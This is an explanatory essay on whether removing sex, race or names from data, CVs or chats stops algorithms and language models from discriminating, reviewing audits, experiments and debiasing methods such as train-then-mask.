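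Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues uploaded deliberately skewed lists, such as lists of only men, and measured the makeup of the audiences Facebook returned. The new version's audiences were skewed by sex and age nearly as much as the old version's. The evidence on race was less direct, because Facebook didn't report users' race to advertisers, but it suggested the same pattern. In 2022, as part of a settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta agreed to stop using the new version.

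In this case the sensitive input really was withheld, but this had almost no effect. That is unsurprising, because the system's job was to find more people like those on the advertiser's list. People on an all-male list differ from other users in many ways connected with being men, so the system reproduced the list's skew through its other inputs. This did not require a biased record of past decisions.

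Amazon's abandoned CV screener combined proxies for sex with a biased label. Reuters reported in 2018 that the company had trained the tool on ten years of CVs, mostly from men, and that it marked down graduates of two women's colleges and CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Amazon made the tool neutral towards those terms but couldn't be sure it wouldn't find other proxies, and disbanded the team by early 2017. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. The case is limited evidence about the effects of withholding sensitive information, because Amazon never published the tool's inputs and the public accounts don't establish that it had tried to hide applicants' sex. They do show that a CV can reveal an applicant's sex even without a field for it.

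Isley, Gaebler and Goel, in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, reproduced the problem under controlled conditions, using 1,112 real applications to a master's programme. They treated the admissions officers' scores, on a scale of 4 to 20, as correct, then biased them by adding an average of b points for men and subtracting b points for women. Next, they trained a model to predict the altered scores from embeddings, which are lists of numbers a language model produces to represent text. They left out the gender field but kept names and pronouns in the documents, and the embeddings still predicted gender with an AUC of 0.996.

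To measure the model's bias, they changed the gendered details in each application and compared the scores for the male and female versions. In theory, the difference should be:

male advantage = −0.67 + 2b × 0.912

In the formula, −0.67 is the model's slight preference for women before the researchers altered the scores, and 2b is the unfair gap between men and women in the altered scores. The 0.912 is how much changing the details raised the estimated probability that an applicant was male, so it measures how clearly the text revealed gender. With b at 2.5, the formula gives men an advantage of 3.9 points, and almost no women remained among the top 20% of applicants. The results from the trained models closely matched the formula.

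Like omitted variable bias, this is a product of two factors, here 0.912 and b. If the inputs contained no trace of gender, the 0.912 would be zero and the model couldn't pass on the unfairness. If the scores were fair, b would be zero and recovering gender would do no harm. Removing gender therefore counters a biased label only if the model can't recover gender from the other inputs, and deleting one field from an application full of names and pronouns doesn't prevent that. Whether redacting the text too would stop a model from discriminating is a separate question.

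Isley and colleagues prefer to choose the model's inputs. They had language models score each application on hundreds of expert-written criteria, such as coursework and work experience, and trained the model on those scores alone. The resulting classes had smaller disparities and better applicants. The idea draws on a theoretical result that removing some inputs can make predictions of the true outcome more accurate when labels are biased. By the same logic, dropping past costs from the hospital algorithm might have helped, since they reflected unequal access to care. Obermeyer and colleagues didn't test that, and diagnoses also depend on access to care.

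### An average that hid the gaps

The hiring company pymetrics did much of what Amazon's critics would have recommended. Instead of reading CVs, it had applicants play short online games that measured traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed and planning ability. A model then compared their play with that of people already doing the job.

For *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues examined Pymetrics' source code and confirmed that the company didn't train its models on demographic data or obvious proxies such as postcodes. It used race and sex only to test finished models, each of which had to meet the four-fifths rule for selection rates before release. The researchers tried to get a biased model past these checks by corrupting the training data, and failed. Pymetrics paid for the audit and some of its employees were co-authors, although the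 outside researchers kept control over the results. The audit didn't cover the models' performance after release.

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied that later stage using records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the test. But US guidelines apply the test to each job separately. When the researchers did so, 10.6% of the positions they could test showed *adverse impact* on Black applicants, meaning the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. Those positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and 14.7% of applications.

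Pooling can hide gaps like these completely. Suppose one model recommends 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants, a second does the reverse, and both receive equal numbers from each group. Each model fails the test, yet together they recommend half of each group. In the real data, only 0.5% of positions showed adverse impact on white applicants, so the failures mostly ran in one direction, but the many positions with small gaps still diluted those with large ones. If Black and Asian applicants to the failing positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most-recommended group, about 40,800 more of their applications would have gone forward.

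Models that passed the test before release could fail it later. Pymetrics ran its tests on a large pool of past players with equal numbers from each racial group, but the people who apply for a particular finance or engineering job may play differently. A model that only just passed could also fall below the 0.8 threshold after a small change in who applies.

Bommasani and colleagues didn't test whether the games reveal race, so their results don't show that proxies caused the gaps. The training labels could also be the cause. Each model learned to pick out people who played like at least 50 current employees, so it could have carried forward an employer's past hiring preferences. The researchers also didn't know how well applicants would have done the job or whether a fairer model was available, and they had no version of the models that used race for comparison. They did establish a measurement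 failure, because an average across employers concealed gaps that appeared when each job was counted separately. Even that count is incomplete, because only about 40% of applicants stated their race.

Amsterdam evaluated its system more carefully and abandoned it as a result. The city built a model called Smart Check to choose which welfare applications officials should investigate for errors or fraud. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* described the project in 2025. The model used 15 inputs, including applicants' assets and past benefits. The designers left out sex and nationality. They also left out postcode because it could reveal ethnic background.

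The city checked the results by group and found that the first version wrongly flagged migrants more often than Dutch people. The inputs may still have indirectly revealed nationality. The training labels may also have been biased, because they came from past investigations and officials had decided whom to investigate. The developers then changed the weight of each past case in training, which largely removed the gap in the stored data.

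The city then tried the model on roughly 1,600 real applications in 2023. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did, but was no better at finding the applications that needed investigation. The city could see the reversal only because it had data on applicants' sex and nationality, which the model wasn't given. The city ended the project later that year.

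## Does redacting a text stop a language model from treating people differently?

Employers that use a language model to screen CVs can redact them first. Redaction goes further than the admissions experiment by Isley and colleagues, which left out the gender field but kept names and pronouns. Even so, researchers have found that models can often infer ethnicity and gender from a redacted CV. Researchers disagree about how much this changes hiring decisions, and most of the effects they have measured are small.

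### What a CV reveals without a name

In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on CVs for jobs in Singapore. They had a language model write a nameless CV for each of 100 real job descriptions. They then made versions of each CV by adding a section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies, written to suggest a Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian man or woman. One version for a Chinese man listed Mandarin, a robotics club and building custom PCs, while one for an Indian woman listed Tamil, classical Indian dance and sewing traditional outfits. Each job had 41 CVs, the original plus five for each of the eight groups, making 4,100 in total. Work experience and education were identical in all 41 CVs for a job.

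When asked to guess, models scored between 0.925 and 0.997 on ethnicity and between 0.911 and 0.980 on gender. The score is F1, which penalises a model both for giving people the wrong label and for missing people who should have it. Suppose a model labels 100 CVs as Malay and 90 of them are, so its precision is 0.9. If there were 120 Malay CVs in total, it found 75% of them, so its recall is 0.75. F1 combines the two:

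F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.9 × 0.75 / 1.65 = 0.82

Tan and colleagues averaged this across groups. A perfect model scores 1.

To find out which clues mattered, they removed them one category at a time. These are the results for Gemini 3 Flash:

| Clues in the CV | F1 for ethnicity | F1 for gender |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Languages | 0.97–0.99 | 0.47 |
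| Languages and activities | 0.97–0.99 | 0.77 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | 0.97–0.99 | 0.86 |
| All four | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Languages alone revealed ethnicity and said nothing about gender, which the model pieced together from several weaker clues.

People could also infer ethnicity and gender from CVs. Tan and colleagues showed CVs to 32 professionals in Singapore, 29 of them Chinese. Once they had seen all the clues, they never mistook one ethnicity for another. They scored 0.96 on gender, although they said they couldn't determine it in 22.5% of cases.

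The near-perfect scores are partly a result of the study's design, because the researchers chose stereotypical clues and told the models to guess from stereotypes. Many real CVs will reveal less.

Tan and colleagues always removed languages last, so their results don't show whether an employer could hide ethnicity by deleting only the line about languages. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) tested what other clues reveal without that information. They wrote 620 CVs for professional jobs in Sydney, all of which listed English as the only language. The CVs differed only in a few sentences about community involvement, activities and interests, which hinted at an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background.

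Nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, identified the intended group 75.7% of the time on average. Every model was always right when the clues were most explicit. With the faintest clues, accuracy ranged from 8.6% to 69.0% across models, compared with 20% for random guessing among the five groups. How much a redacted CV reveals depends heavily on what the applicant wrote and which model reads it.

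Clues in prose are also harder to remove than a line about languages. A program can delete a labelled field, but an employer who wants to hide that an applicant volunteered at a mosque would have to rewrite the sentence or drop the whole section, including anything relevant to the job.

### Two experiments that disagree about hiring

Tan and colleagues also tested whether these clues changed hiring decisions. In one test, a model compared each CV with a version without the extra section and chose the stronger candidate. They ran every comparison twice, swapping the order, and counted a win as 1 and a tie as 0.5. If the extra details made no difference, every group would average 0.5.

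All four ethnic groups did better than that, averaging between 0.56 and 0.65 depending on the type of job, so models generally preferred a CV with the section to one without it. This preference isn't itself ethnic bias, but it was stronger for some groups than others. In a typical model, the most and least favoured of the eight groups were about 6.5 percentage points apart. Chinese men did best, with an average rank of 1.3 out of eight, and Indian candidates did worst.

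In the other test, models scored each CV separately from 1 to 100. The researchers then counted how often each group's CVs got the highest score for the job. Chinese men again ranked highest on average and Malay women lowest, and men ranked above women in all four ethnic groups. The gap between the highest- and lowest-ranked groups averaged 6.3 points.

This second measure is strict, because a candidate who scores one point below the top counts as a failure, just like one who scores 30 points below. The score differences were small. In most models, each group's average was within 2% of the model's overall average, or about 1.4 points for a model that typically gives 70. But the ranking of the groups was moderately to strongly consistent across models, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

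Tan and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that the differences in treatment come only from reasonable inferences about skills, such as that someone from a robotics club has useful technical skills. Chinese candidates had the highest average win rate in male-dominated, female-dominated and mixed occupations. When the researchers varied only the line about languages, the Chinese version won most often in all four models they tested. The gap between the most and least successful languages ranged from 0.8 points in one model to 13.3 in another.

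But the language test has the same problem. None of the jobs required Mandarin, but an employer in Singapore might value it. The Caucasian candidates also listed two European languages besides English, while most of the others listed one additional language. Some of the preference could therefore be for language skills.

Chen and Xiao found almost no effect on scores. When they compared minority candidates with Anglo ones, any effect common to the minority groups was smaller than 0.13 points out of 100. Opposite effects on different groups could cancel out in this average, but the groups' rankings varied unpredictably from model to model, which doesn't suggest a shared bias.

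### The problem with forbidding ties

Chen and Xiao got one alarming result, but then showed that their own method had produced it. When they made models choose between two CVs and forbade ties, the models selected other candidates 0.39 times as often as Anglo candidates, less than half the 0.8 ratio that the four-fifths rule requires. That is like winning 28% of contests and losing 72%. When they allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie in at least 94% of comparisons, and the apparent bias disappeared.

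A forced choice, like a yes-or-no cutoff, can exaggerate a tiny preference, because a candidate the model always rates very slightly lower will lose every time. Factors unrelated to ethnicity also affected the results. The models overwhelmingly chose whichever CV came first, and they tended to prefer a CV with the extra section to one without it. A version of that section with no ethnic clues won 64.8% of the time, compared with 58.8% to 63.4% for the versions with them. Chen and Xiao interpret this as a preference for more complete CVs. The results could also reflect a slight penalty for mentioning any background, including Anglo.

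Allowing ties doesn't settle whether a model is biased, because a tie can hide a small preference. An employer with one interview slot left can't accept a tie, so a forced choice may be closer to how the employer would use the model. The employer could still allow ties and break them at random, which would keep a negligible preference from deciding who gets the interview.

The option to declare a tie can't explain why the two studies disagree, though. Tan and colleagues call their comparison a forced choice, but their prompt told models to declare a tie if the candidates were equally suitable. Other differences between the studies are more promising explanations.

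| | Tan and colleagues | Chen and Xiao |
|---|---|---|
| Languages listed | Different for each ethnic group | English for everyone |
| Candidates' qualifications | Slightly below the requirements | All essential requirements met |
| CVs before adding clues | 100 | 20 |
| Models | 18, including large commercial ones | 9 small or medium-sized open-weight ones |
| Setting | Singapore | Sydney |

Languages probably account for part of the disagreement, since Tan and colleagues found that they can change decisions even when nothing else differs. The candidates' qualifications may also matter. Small differences are unlikely to change the decision when a candidate is clearly good enough, and most of Chen and Xiao's models shortlisted everyone, so their shortlisting rates could not differ between groups. Tan and colleagues gave their candidates too little experience and a missing skill, so the decisions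 were closer. Chen and Xiao also calculated how often each group got the top score, but with only 20 underlying CVs, the results were too imprecise to confirm or contradict the pattern from Singapore.

Running both sets of CVs through the same models would be a good test of these explanations. Until someone does that, it is unsafe to assume either that a redacted CV is neutral or that a model that infers ethnicity from it will act on that information.

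Asking models to explain their decisions does not reliably reduce the gap between groups. When Tan and colleagues had models write two or three sentences before each decision, the average gap rose slightly, from 6.5 to 7.2 points in the comparisons and from 6.3 to 7.2 in the scoring test, though some models improved. Telling four smaller models that identical candidates should receive identical scores reduced the average gap only from 6.7 points to 6.1.

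### Which groups do models favour?

As with human recruiters, the effect of hiding names from a model depends on whom the model favours when it can see the names. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested which candidates 14 models favour. For about 6,000 real US job adverts, they wrote pairs of profiles that were identical except for a distinctively Black or white name, and asked each model whether to invite the candidate to a phone interview. A similar test compared men's and women's names.

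| Model | Racial gap, in percentage points | Gender gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 2.12 in favour of white names | 1.92 in favour of men |
| Models from 2024 onwards | From no clear gap to 3.01 in favour of Black names | From no clear gap to 5.80 in favour of women |

The 2023 model's racial gap was larger than the 1.6-point gap that an earlier field experiment found among human recruiters at large US companies. None of the later models significantly favoured white or male names. OpenAI's models favoured white names in 2023, slightly favoured Black names in 2024, and showed no clear preference in 2026.

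Gao and colleagues think the reversal may have been caused by developers' efforts, after initial training, to make models behave well. The timing is consistent with this, but they tested only one model from 2023, and later models differed greatly. Two of Meta's models, released four months apart in 2024, had gaps of 3.01 and 0.16 points.

The direction of the bias also depends on the task. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues changed names, pronouns and similar details in real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. The models they tested, including a version of GPT-3.5, generally rated women above men and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants above white ones. So GPT-3.5 favoured opposite groups in the two studies. The district was unusually diverse, but replacing its name with that of a mostly white district in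 West Virginia didn't change the pattern.

These experiments left the names in, so they don't test redaction directly, but they suggest that with several recent models, hiding names would take away a small advantage from Black applicants and women. Hiding names may also not be enough to remove the bias, because Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found that college names alone can trigger similar effects. They reduced these effects by editing the models' internal calculations.

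Recent models tend to favour women when given a name, but they favoured men in the scoring test on nameless CVs from Singapore. The two studies even share some models, such as DeepSeek-V3.1. One possible explanation is that developers have trained models to be careful about obvious signals, such as names, but that this training doesn't cover hobbies and languages. Redaction would then remove the signals that models handle carefully and leave the others. This is speculative, because the studies also differ in country, ethnic groups and prompts.

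### Redacting real applications

Gaebler and colleagues also tested redaction on 801 of the teaching applications. Each contained a CV and a transcript of a video interview, so they gave much more information than the artificial CVs in the other experiments. The researchers removed names, pronouns, titles, colleges and references to race or family roles, then had GPT-3.5 rate both the redacted and original versions from 1 to 5.

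Redacting the applications changed individual ratings but left the ratios between groups' selection rates about the same, according to the *Supplemental Material for "Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities"*. A simple statistical model could still predict applicants' race and gender from the redacted applications almost as well as from the originals, perhaps because of the jobs applicants had held or the way they spoke.

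The result shows that an employer shouldn't expect redaction to close a gap in selection rates, whatever its cause, but it doesn't show that GPT-3.5 recovered applicants' race and gender and kept discriminating. Swapping names had changed selection rates by only a few percentage points, so removing names could never have changed the ratios much. Any remaining differences between groups might reflect real differences in experience or interview answers, which the researchers couldn't measure independently. The estimates were also imprecise.

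### When a model writes the CV

Many applicants now use language models to write their CVs, and the models can add clues the applicants never supplied. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, gave models 30 real, anonymous profiles from a German job-matching service. They paired each profile with 40 names, half men's and half women's, half German and half Turkish, and had the models write a CV for every combination. They then removed the names, replaced gendered job titles with neutral forms, and trained a simple classifier to guess the gender of the missing name from the words in the CV.

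| Model that wrote the CVs | Gender guessed correctly | German or Turkish name guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 87.7% | 52.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.5% | 50.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 67.0% | 50.0% |

Guessing gender at random would be right 50% of the time. The most reliable clue to gender was *Fachkraft*, a neutral German word for a skilled worker or specialist. All three models used it more in CVs for women. For men, GPT-4o-mini tended to use *Fachmann*, which means the same but is grammatically masculine, and Gemini used *Profi*. Replacing *Fachmann* with the combined form *Fach-mann/-frau* didn't remove the clue, because that form still appeared mostly in men's CVs.

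The profiles contained no information about gender, so the models must have added it in response to the name. An applicant can avoid this by leaving their name out of the prompt and adding it afterwards. Redacting the finished CV is too late because the model has already used the name to write it.

This experiment tested only whether a classifier could recover gender from CVs. The classifier learned the pattern from hundreds of CVs labelled by gender, and a language model that reads a single CV may not connect *Fachkraft* with women. The greater danger is a screening model trained on past decisions that favoured men, because it could learn to mark down CVs containing *Fachkraft*, just as Amazon's tool marked down CVs containing the word "women's".

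### People who never say who they are

A person who asks a chatbot for advice may not mention their name, race or gender, which leaves nothing obvious to redact. The chatbot's answer can still depend on what they have written so far. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) took 8,011 real conversations between chatbots and about 1,400 people who had separately reported their gender, ethnicity, age and other details. They added the same questions to the end of every conversation and compared two models' answers. The questions covered medical symptoms, legal rights, government benefits, politically charged facts and what starting salary to ask for.

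For some topics, the answers to over half the questions differed significantly between Black and white users or between women and men. These differences may be small, because a statistical test on thousands of conversations can detect even very small ones. The medical and legal questions were also the ones each model had been least certain about, so its answers to them were probably easier to sway.

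The average effects were much more modest:

- **Pay:** Both models recommended lower salaries to non-white users than to white users with the same qualifications. The largest gap between groups was just over $400, or 0.5% of an $80,000 salary.
- **Medicine:** Both models were generally more likely to tell non-white users to seek medical attention for the same symptoms, with the exception of people of mixed ethnicity. They were less likely to tell older people to.
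- **Law:** One model gave women more legally favourable answers than men. Across the various groups, the two models' biases tended to point in opposite directions.

The plotted effects of gender and ethnicity on yes-or-no answers were about 0.1 or less in log-odds, which would move a 50% chance by at most 2.5 percentage points. Even a small difference could matter if millions of people ask a chatbot whether to see a doctor. Despite its title, the study doesn't establish that writing style caused the differences. Some users may have stated their identity during the conversation, and the groups may have talked about different things.

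Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) investigated that second possibility in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*. They used the same conversations plus 26,521 others, and asked three different models the same kinds of questions. The differences between groups were again small. Where they were statistically significant, recommended pay differed between the groups furthest apart by $342 on average and $883 at most. The corresponding gap on legal questions averaged 0.7 percentage points and never exceeded 1.3. Gaps were largest on benefits questions, averaging 2.2 points and reaching 4.9. The average gap on medical questions fell between the legal and benefits averages.

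Individual conversations had much larger effects. Depending on the earlier conversation, recommended salaries differed by as much as $20,000, and the share of "yes" answers by as much as 50 percentage points. The topic of the conversation was usually the best predictor of these differences. One model recommended higher pay after a chat about luxury travel and lower pay after one about job hunting or a tight budget. Users who had discussed pets were more likely to be told to see a doctor.

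The researchers also compared pairs of users. The table shows the average difference between the salaries that Gemma, one of the models, recommended to the two users in each pair.

| | Same demographic group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,483 | $1,508 |
| Different topics | $1,677 | $1,681 |

Belonging to different groups added $4 to $25, while discussing different topics added $173 to $194. Most of the variation remained even when group and topic both matched, partly because the topic categories were broad.

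Differences in topic can produce a gap between groups even if the model doesn't infer anyone's identity. For example, younger people were more likely to discuss job hunting, which lowered the recommended salary, so they got slightly lower recommendations. But topic doesn't explain all of the difference, since adding it to the statistical analysis reduced the influence of demographic traits by only about 15%.

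Neplenbroek and colleagues asked Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, to identify seven traits from a conversation. It identified only two, gender and English proficiency, more accurately than it would have by always choosing the most common answer. Ordinary conversations evidently contain far fewer clues to such traits than CVs in which researchers have planted many.

Writing style seems to matter less than topic. Tonneau and colleagues (cited in Neplenbroek and colleagues) found that the readability of a conversation predicts a model's answers but accounts for little of the variation between them.

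Because the problem is the earlier conversation, asking an important question in a new chat should avoid much of it, provided the chatbot doesn't remember earlier chats. Neplenbroek and colleagues tried telling models not to base their advice on the user's characteristics, but this worked only for political questions. Their experiment is somewhat artificial, since people rarely ask about salaries straight after discussing their pets, and the researchers who gathered the second collection supplied the opening message for much of it.

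### Guesses about identity, and dialect

Models can also guess traits they have no evidence for. Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DAIQ*, gave 18 models 212 neutral questions, such as what to know before going on a cruise, and asked them to infer who had written each one. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 nearly always guessed, while GPT-5 almost always declined. Most models that guessed tended to assume that the writer was male, white, urban and well educated.

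A model that assumes everyone is white hasn't recovered the redacted information, since it can't tell white users from anyone else. Its advice could still suit some people better than others. The prompt asked the models to speculate, so the results don't show how often they speculate when simply answering a question.

Dialect is a more direct clue to a person's identity. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) compared stating an identity with signalling it through language. They asked two fairly small models to complete sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. Some prompts began with a statement such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive", while others gave the instruction in African American English or Singlish, an English dialect spoken in Singapore.

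Saying that the user was Black made the models refuse more often, but writing in dialect cut refusals almost to zero and brought the answers slightly closer to the original Wikipedia text. Dialect also produced more negative content, particularly about politics and religion. Haq and Saldías suggest that safety training makes models react to explicit mentions of identity but overlook the same information when it comes through dialect.

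That fits with older research they describe, by Hofmann and colleagues. In that research, models spoke positively about African Americans when race was mentioned but judged people who wrote in African American English negatively. If this pattern is general, telling users not to mention their race could prevent one kind of unequal treatment but not another.

The new experiment is limited evidence for that, because the researchers wrote the dialect themselves and used it only in a single line of instructions. The dialect prompts also asked for help, while the standard English prompt gave an order, so dialect may not explain all of the difference. Completing a sentence from Wikipedia is also very different from advising someone about their health, legal rights or pay.

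## Can a model learn from the attribute and still decide without it?

If a lender deletes the sex column before training, the model spreads the effect of sex over the remaining inputs. The lender could instead keep the column during training, so that the model can measure that effect separately, and then hide each applicant's sex when making decisions. The finished model would ignore sex, like a model trained without the column, but would weight the other inputs differently. Developers can do something similar inside a neural network by finding where it represents race or sex and overwriting that information.

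### Train, then mask

Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi (2019), in *Eliminating Latent Discrimination*, call the simplest version "train-then-mask". It has three steps:

1. Train the most accurate model possible on all the inputs, including the sensitive attribute.
2. When making predictions, enter the same value of the attribute for everyone, such as "woman" for every applicant.
3. Add a constant to every score, chosen on separate data to make the decisions as accurate as possible.

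Including sex in training prevents omitted variable bias, because the model can no longer improve its fit by attributing the effect of sex to a proxy. Entering the same sex for every applicant when scoring them ensures that two applicants who differ only in sex get the same score. Treating everyone as a woman shifts all the men's scores in the same direction, and a constant corrects for that shift.

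The 200 invented borrowers show how this differs from deleting the column. Suppose the lender also knows who buys shaving foam. As before, 80% of men and 20% of women buy it, and it has no effect of its own on repayment. A model trained with sex learns that a short credit history adds 5 points of risk, being a man adds 5 and buying foam adds nothing. If the lender then enters "woman" for everyone, the model predicts a risk of 10% for borrowers with short histories and 5% for those with long ones. These predictions average 7.5%, but 10% of borrowers default, so in this example the lender adds 2.5 points to every score.

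| Borrowers | Women's real risk | Men's real risk | Prediction with sex deleted | Prediction with train-then-mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short history, buys foam | 10% | 15% | 13.6% | 12.5% |
| Short history, no foam | 10% | 15% | 10.7% | 12.5% |
| Long history, buys foam | 5% | 10% | 9.3% | 7.5% |
| Long history, no foam | 5% | 10% | 6.4% | 7.5% |

The model trained without sex adds about 3 points for buying foam. It therefore rates a woman who buys foam as riskier than a woman with the same credit history who doesn't, although they are equally likely to default. Ghili and colleagues call this *latent discrimination*. A model fails their test if it ranks two people from the same group differently from the most accurate model that uses every input. Train-then-mask passes here because it gives foam no weight.

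Train-then-mask doesn't necessarily help women, though. If the lender approved everyone with a predicted risk of up to 11%, it would lend to 88 women and 68 men using the blind model, and to 40 women and 60 men using train-then-mask. Women are the safer group in this example, and with the column deleted, not buying foam lowered a person's predicted risk partly because it was a sign of being a woman. Women lose that advantage under train-then-mask because it blocks proxies whether they help or hurt a group.

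Ghili and colleagues tested the method on the Adult income data with a linear model.

| Model | Women classed as high earners | Men classed as high earners | Gap in points | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex included | 7.8% | 24.8% | 17.0 | 82.5% |
| Sex deleted | 8.0% | 24.3% | 16.3 | 82.4% |
| Train-then-mask | 9.6% | 18.8% | 9.2 | 82.3% |

Deleting sex barely changed the gap, probably because the data still included proxies such as "husband" and "wife". Train-then-mask nearly halved it, mostly by classing fewer men as high earners. The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look, since a model that classed nobody as a high earner would be right 75.6% of the time. Train-then-mask had a smaller advantage over deletion in the COMPAS data, where the racial gap was 35 points with race included, 22 with race deleted and 20 with train-then-mask. Deletion alone achieved most of that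 reduction.

The method is most attractive when past decisions penalised a group directly. Ghili and colleagues give the example of a college that admits three of four applicants from group A and two of four from group B. Group A has much better test scores, but the college rejected one group A applicant and admitted a group B applicant with an identical record. Forcing equal admission rates would make things worse for group A. Train-then-mask would attribute the penalty to group membership and then drop it. But it would also drop a real difference in risk between groups, like the one between the invented men and women, because the model can't distinguish that from an unfair penalty.

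The method also assumes that the other inputs relate to the outcome in the same way in every group. In the colorectal cancer study, family history predicted cancer mainly in white participants. Entering "white" for everyone would overstate its importance for Black patients, and entering "Black" would give it almost no weight for anyone. Neural networks can learn many such interactions. When Ghili and colleagues used a neural network on German credit records, with age as the sensitive attribute, train-then-mask still reversed the order of 26% of same-group pairs, compared with 33% when they deleted age.

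Very strong proxies are another problem. If a CV reveals sex almost perfectly, a model can fit past decisions equally well by putting weight on the CV's text or on the sex field. Masking the field leaves any weight on the text in place.

### Hiring people who resemble a group

Unlike train-then-mask, which doesn't aim for any particular gap in selection rates between groups, many methods use the attribute during training to bring those rates closer together, then produce a model that doesn't receive the attribute. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2018), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, object that such a model can equalise the rates only by favouring people whose other characteristics resemble those of the group it is meant to help.

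Suppose an employer has ten jobs and 16 applicants, eight women and eight men, each with a test score. It wants to hire five women and five men, but its model isn't given anyone's sex. The only clue to an applicant's sex is whether their CV mentions netball, which five of the women and one of the men play. The model can meet the target by adding 20 points for netball and selecting everyone who then has at least 80.

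| Applicants | Test score | Ten highest scores | Netball bonus | Top five of each sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 woman, no netball | 74 | Hired | Rejected | Hired |
| 2 women, netball | 72 | Hired | Hired | Hired |
| 2 women, netball | 65 | Rejected | Hired | Hired |
| 1 woman, netball | 60 | Rejected | Hired | Rejected |
| 2 women, no netball | 50 | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| 4 men, no netball | 80 | Hired | Hired | Hired |
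| 1 man, no netball | 75 | Hired | Rejected | Hired |
| 2 men, no netball | 72 | Hired | Rejected | Rejected |
| 1 man, netball | 60 | Rejected | Hired | Rejected |

With the netball bonus, the employer hires the right number of women and men, but it rejects the strongest woman because she doesn't play netball and hires the weakest man because he does. An employer that could see sex would hire the top five women and the top five men, whose average score would be 74.3, compared with 71.4 under the bonus.

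Lipton and colleagues found the same pattern with a published fairness method. In their simulation, past hiring had depended only on work experience, which men had more of, and hair length indicated sex. The method raised women's hiring rate from 26% of men's to 105%, but accuracy fell from 96% to 74%. Several women with at least 12 years' experience were rejected because they had short hair.

The researchers also used real records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme. Men and women had been admitted at nearly equal rates, so the researchers simulated discrimination by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. In the test half of the data, the fairness method then changed 43 people from admitted to rejected, including five women whose other details were more typical of men. That number is small partly because gender was hard to predict from the records (an AUC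 of 0.59).

Lipton and colleagues prove that for any chosen selection rates, the most accurate approach is to predict with all the information, including the attribute, and set a separate cutoff for each group. In the admissions data, the fairness method couldn't raise women's admission rate above 77.6% of men's. Separate cutoffs could make the rates almost equal while lowering accuracy by less than one further point. However, they require the attribute at decision time, and US law forbids them for employment tests.

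The objection applies only partly to train-then-mask. Like any model that doesn't receive the attribute, it can't be more accurate than a model with separate cutoffs for each group. But it isn't trained to meet a target that it could reach by guessing people's groups, and it preserves the ranking within each group if the other inputs work the same way in both.

### What happens inside a network pushed towards equal selection

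Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) found in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* that neural networks trained to select men and women at equal rates tend to encode what distinguishes the two groups, although they could in principle equalise the rates by discarding it. They trained networks on photographs of celebrities to predict traits such as whether someone was smiling, and added a penalty for selecting one group more often than another. For each of 72 pairs of a predicted trait and a protected one, they trained 12 networks with increasingly strong penalties. They then tested how accurately a simple classifier could read the protected trait from each network's last layer.

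In 71 of the 72 pairs, a stronger penalty was associated with more accurate recovery, and in 62 the association was statistically significant. For networks predicting whether people had labelled a face "attractive", the accuracy of recovering gender rose by more than 8 points, to 98%.

This makes sense because the penalty applies only to the final decisions, and the easiest way to reduce it is to raise one group's scores and lower the other's, which requires telling the groups apart. To check this explanation, Lohaus and colleagues built a network with two outputs, one for attractiveness and one for gender, and added a fixed multiple of the gender output to the attractiveness score. The result matched the penalised network's decisions about as closely as a second penalised network trained from a different random starting point did.

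They then replaced each person's gender output with a typical value for the other gender. For the networks closest to equal selection, this changed up to about 30% of decisions, whereas retraining alone changed about 7%. This is strong evidence that the networks used gender as well as recovering it, although the test altered the two-output copy instead of the penalised network. Few decisions changed in the smiling task, where the penalty had only reduced the selection gap from about 15 points to 10. Photographs also reveal gender much more clearly than most loan applications do.

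An employer that buys a "fair" model of this kind may therefore think the model ignores gender when it actually applies different standards to people who look like men and people who look like women. To avoid this, a developer has to work on the model's internal representation as well as its decisions.

### Editing race and gender out of a language model

When a language model reads a CV, there is no sex column to mask, and redacting the text still leaves clues. The alternative is to let the model read the whole text, then neutralise race and gender in its internal calculations.

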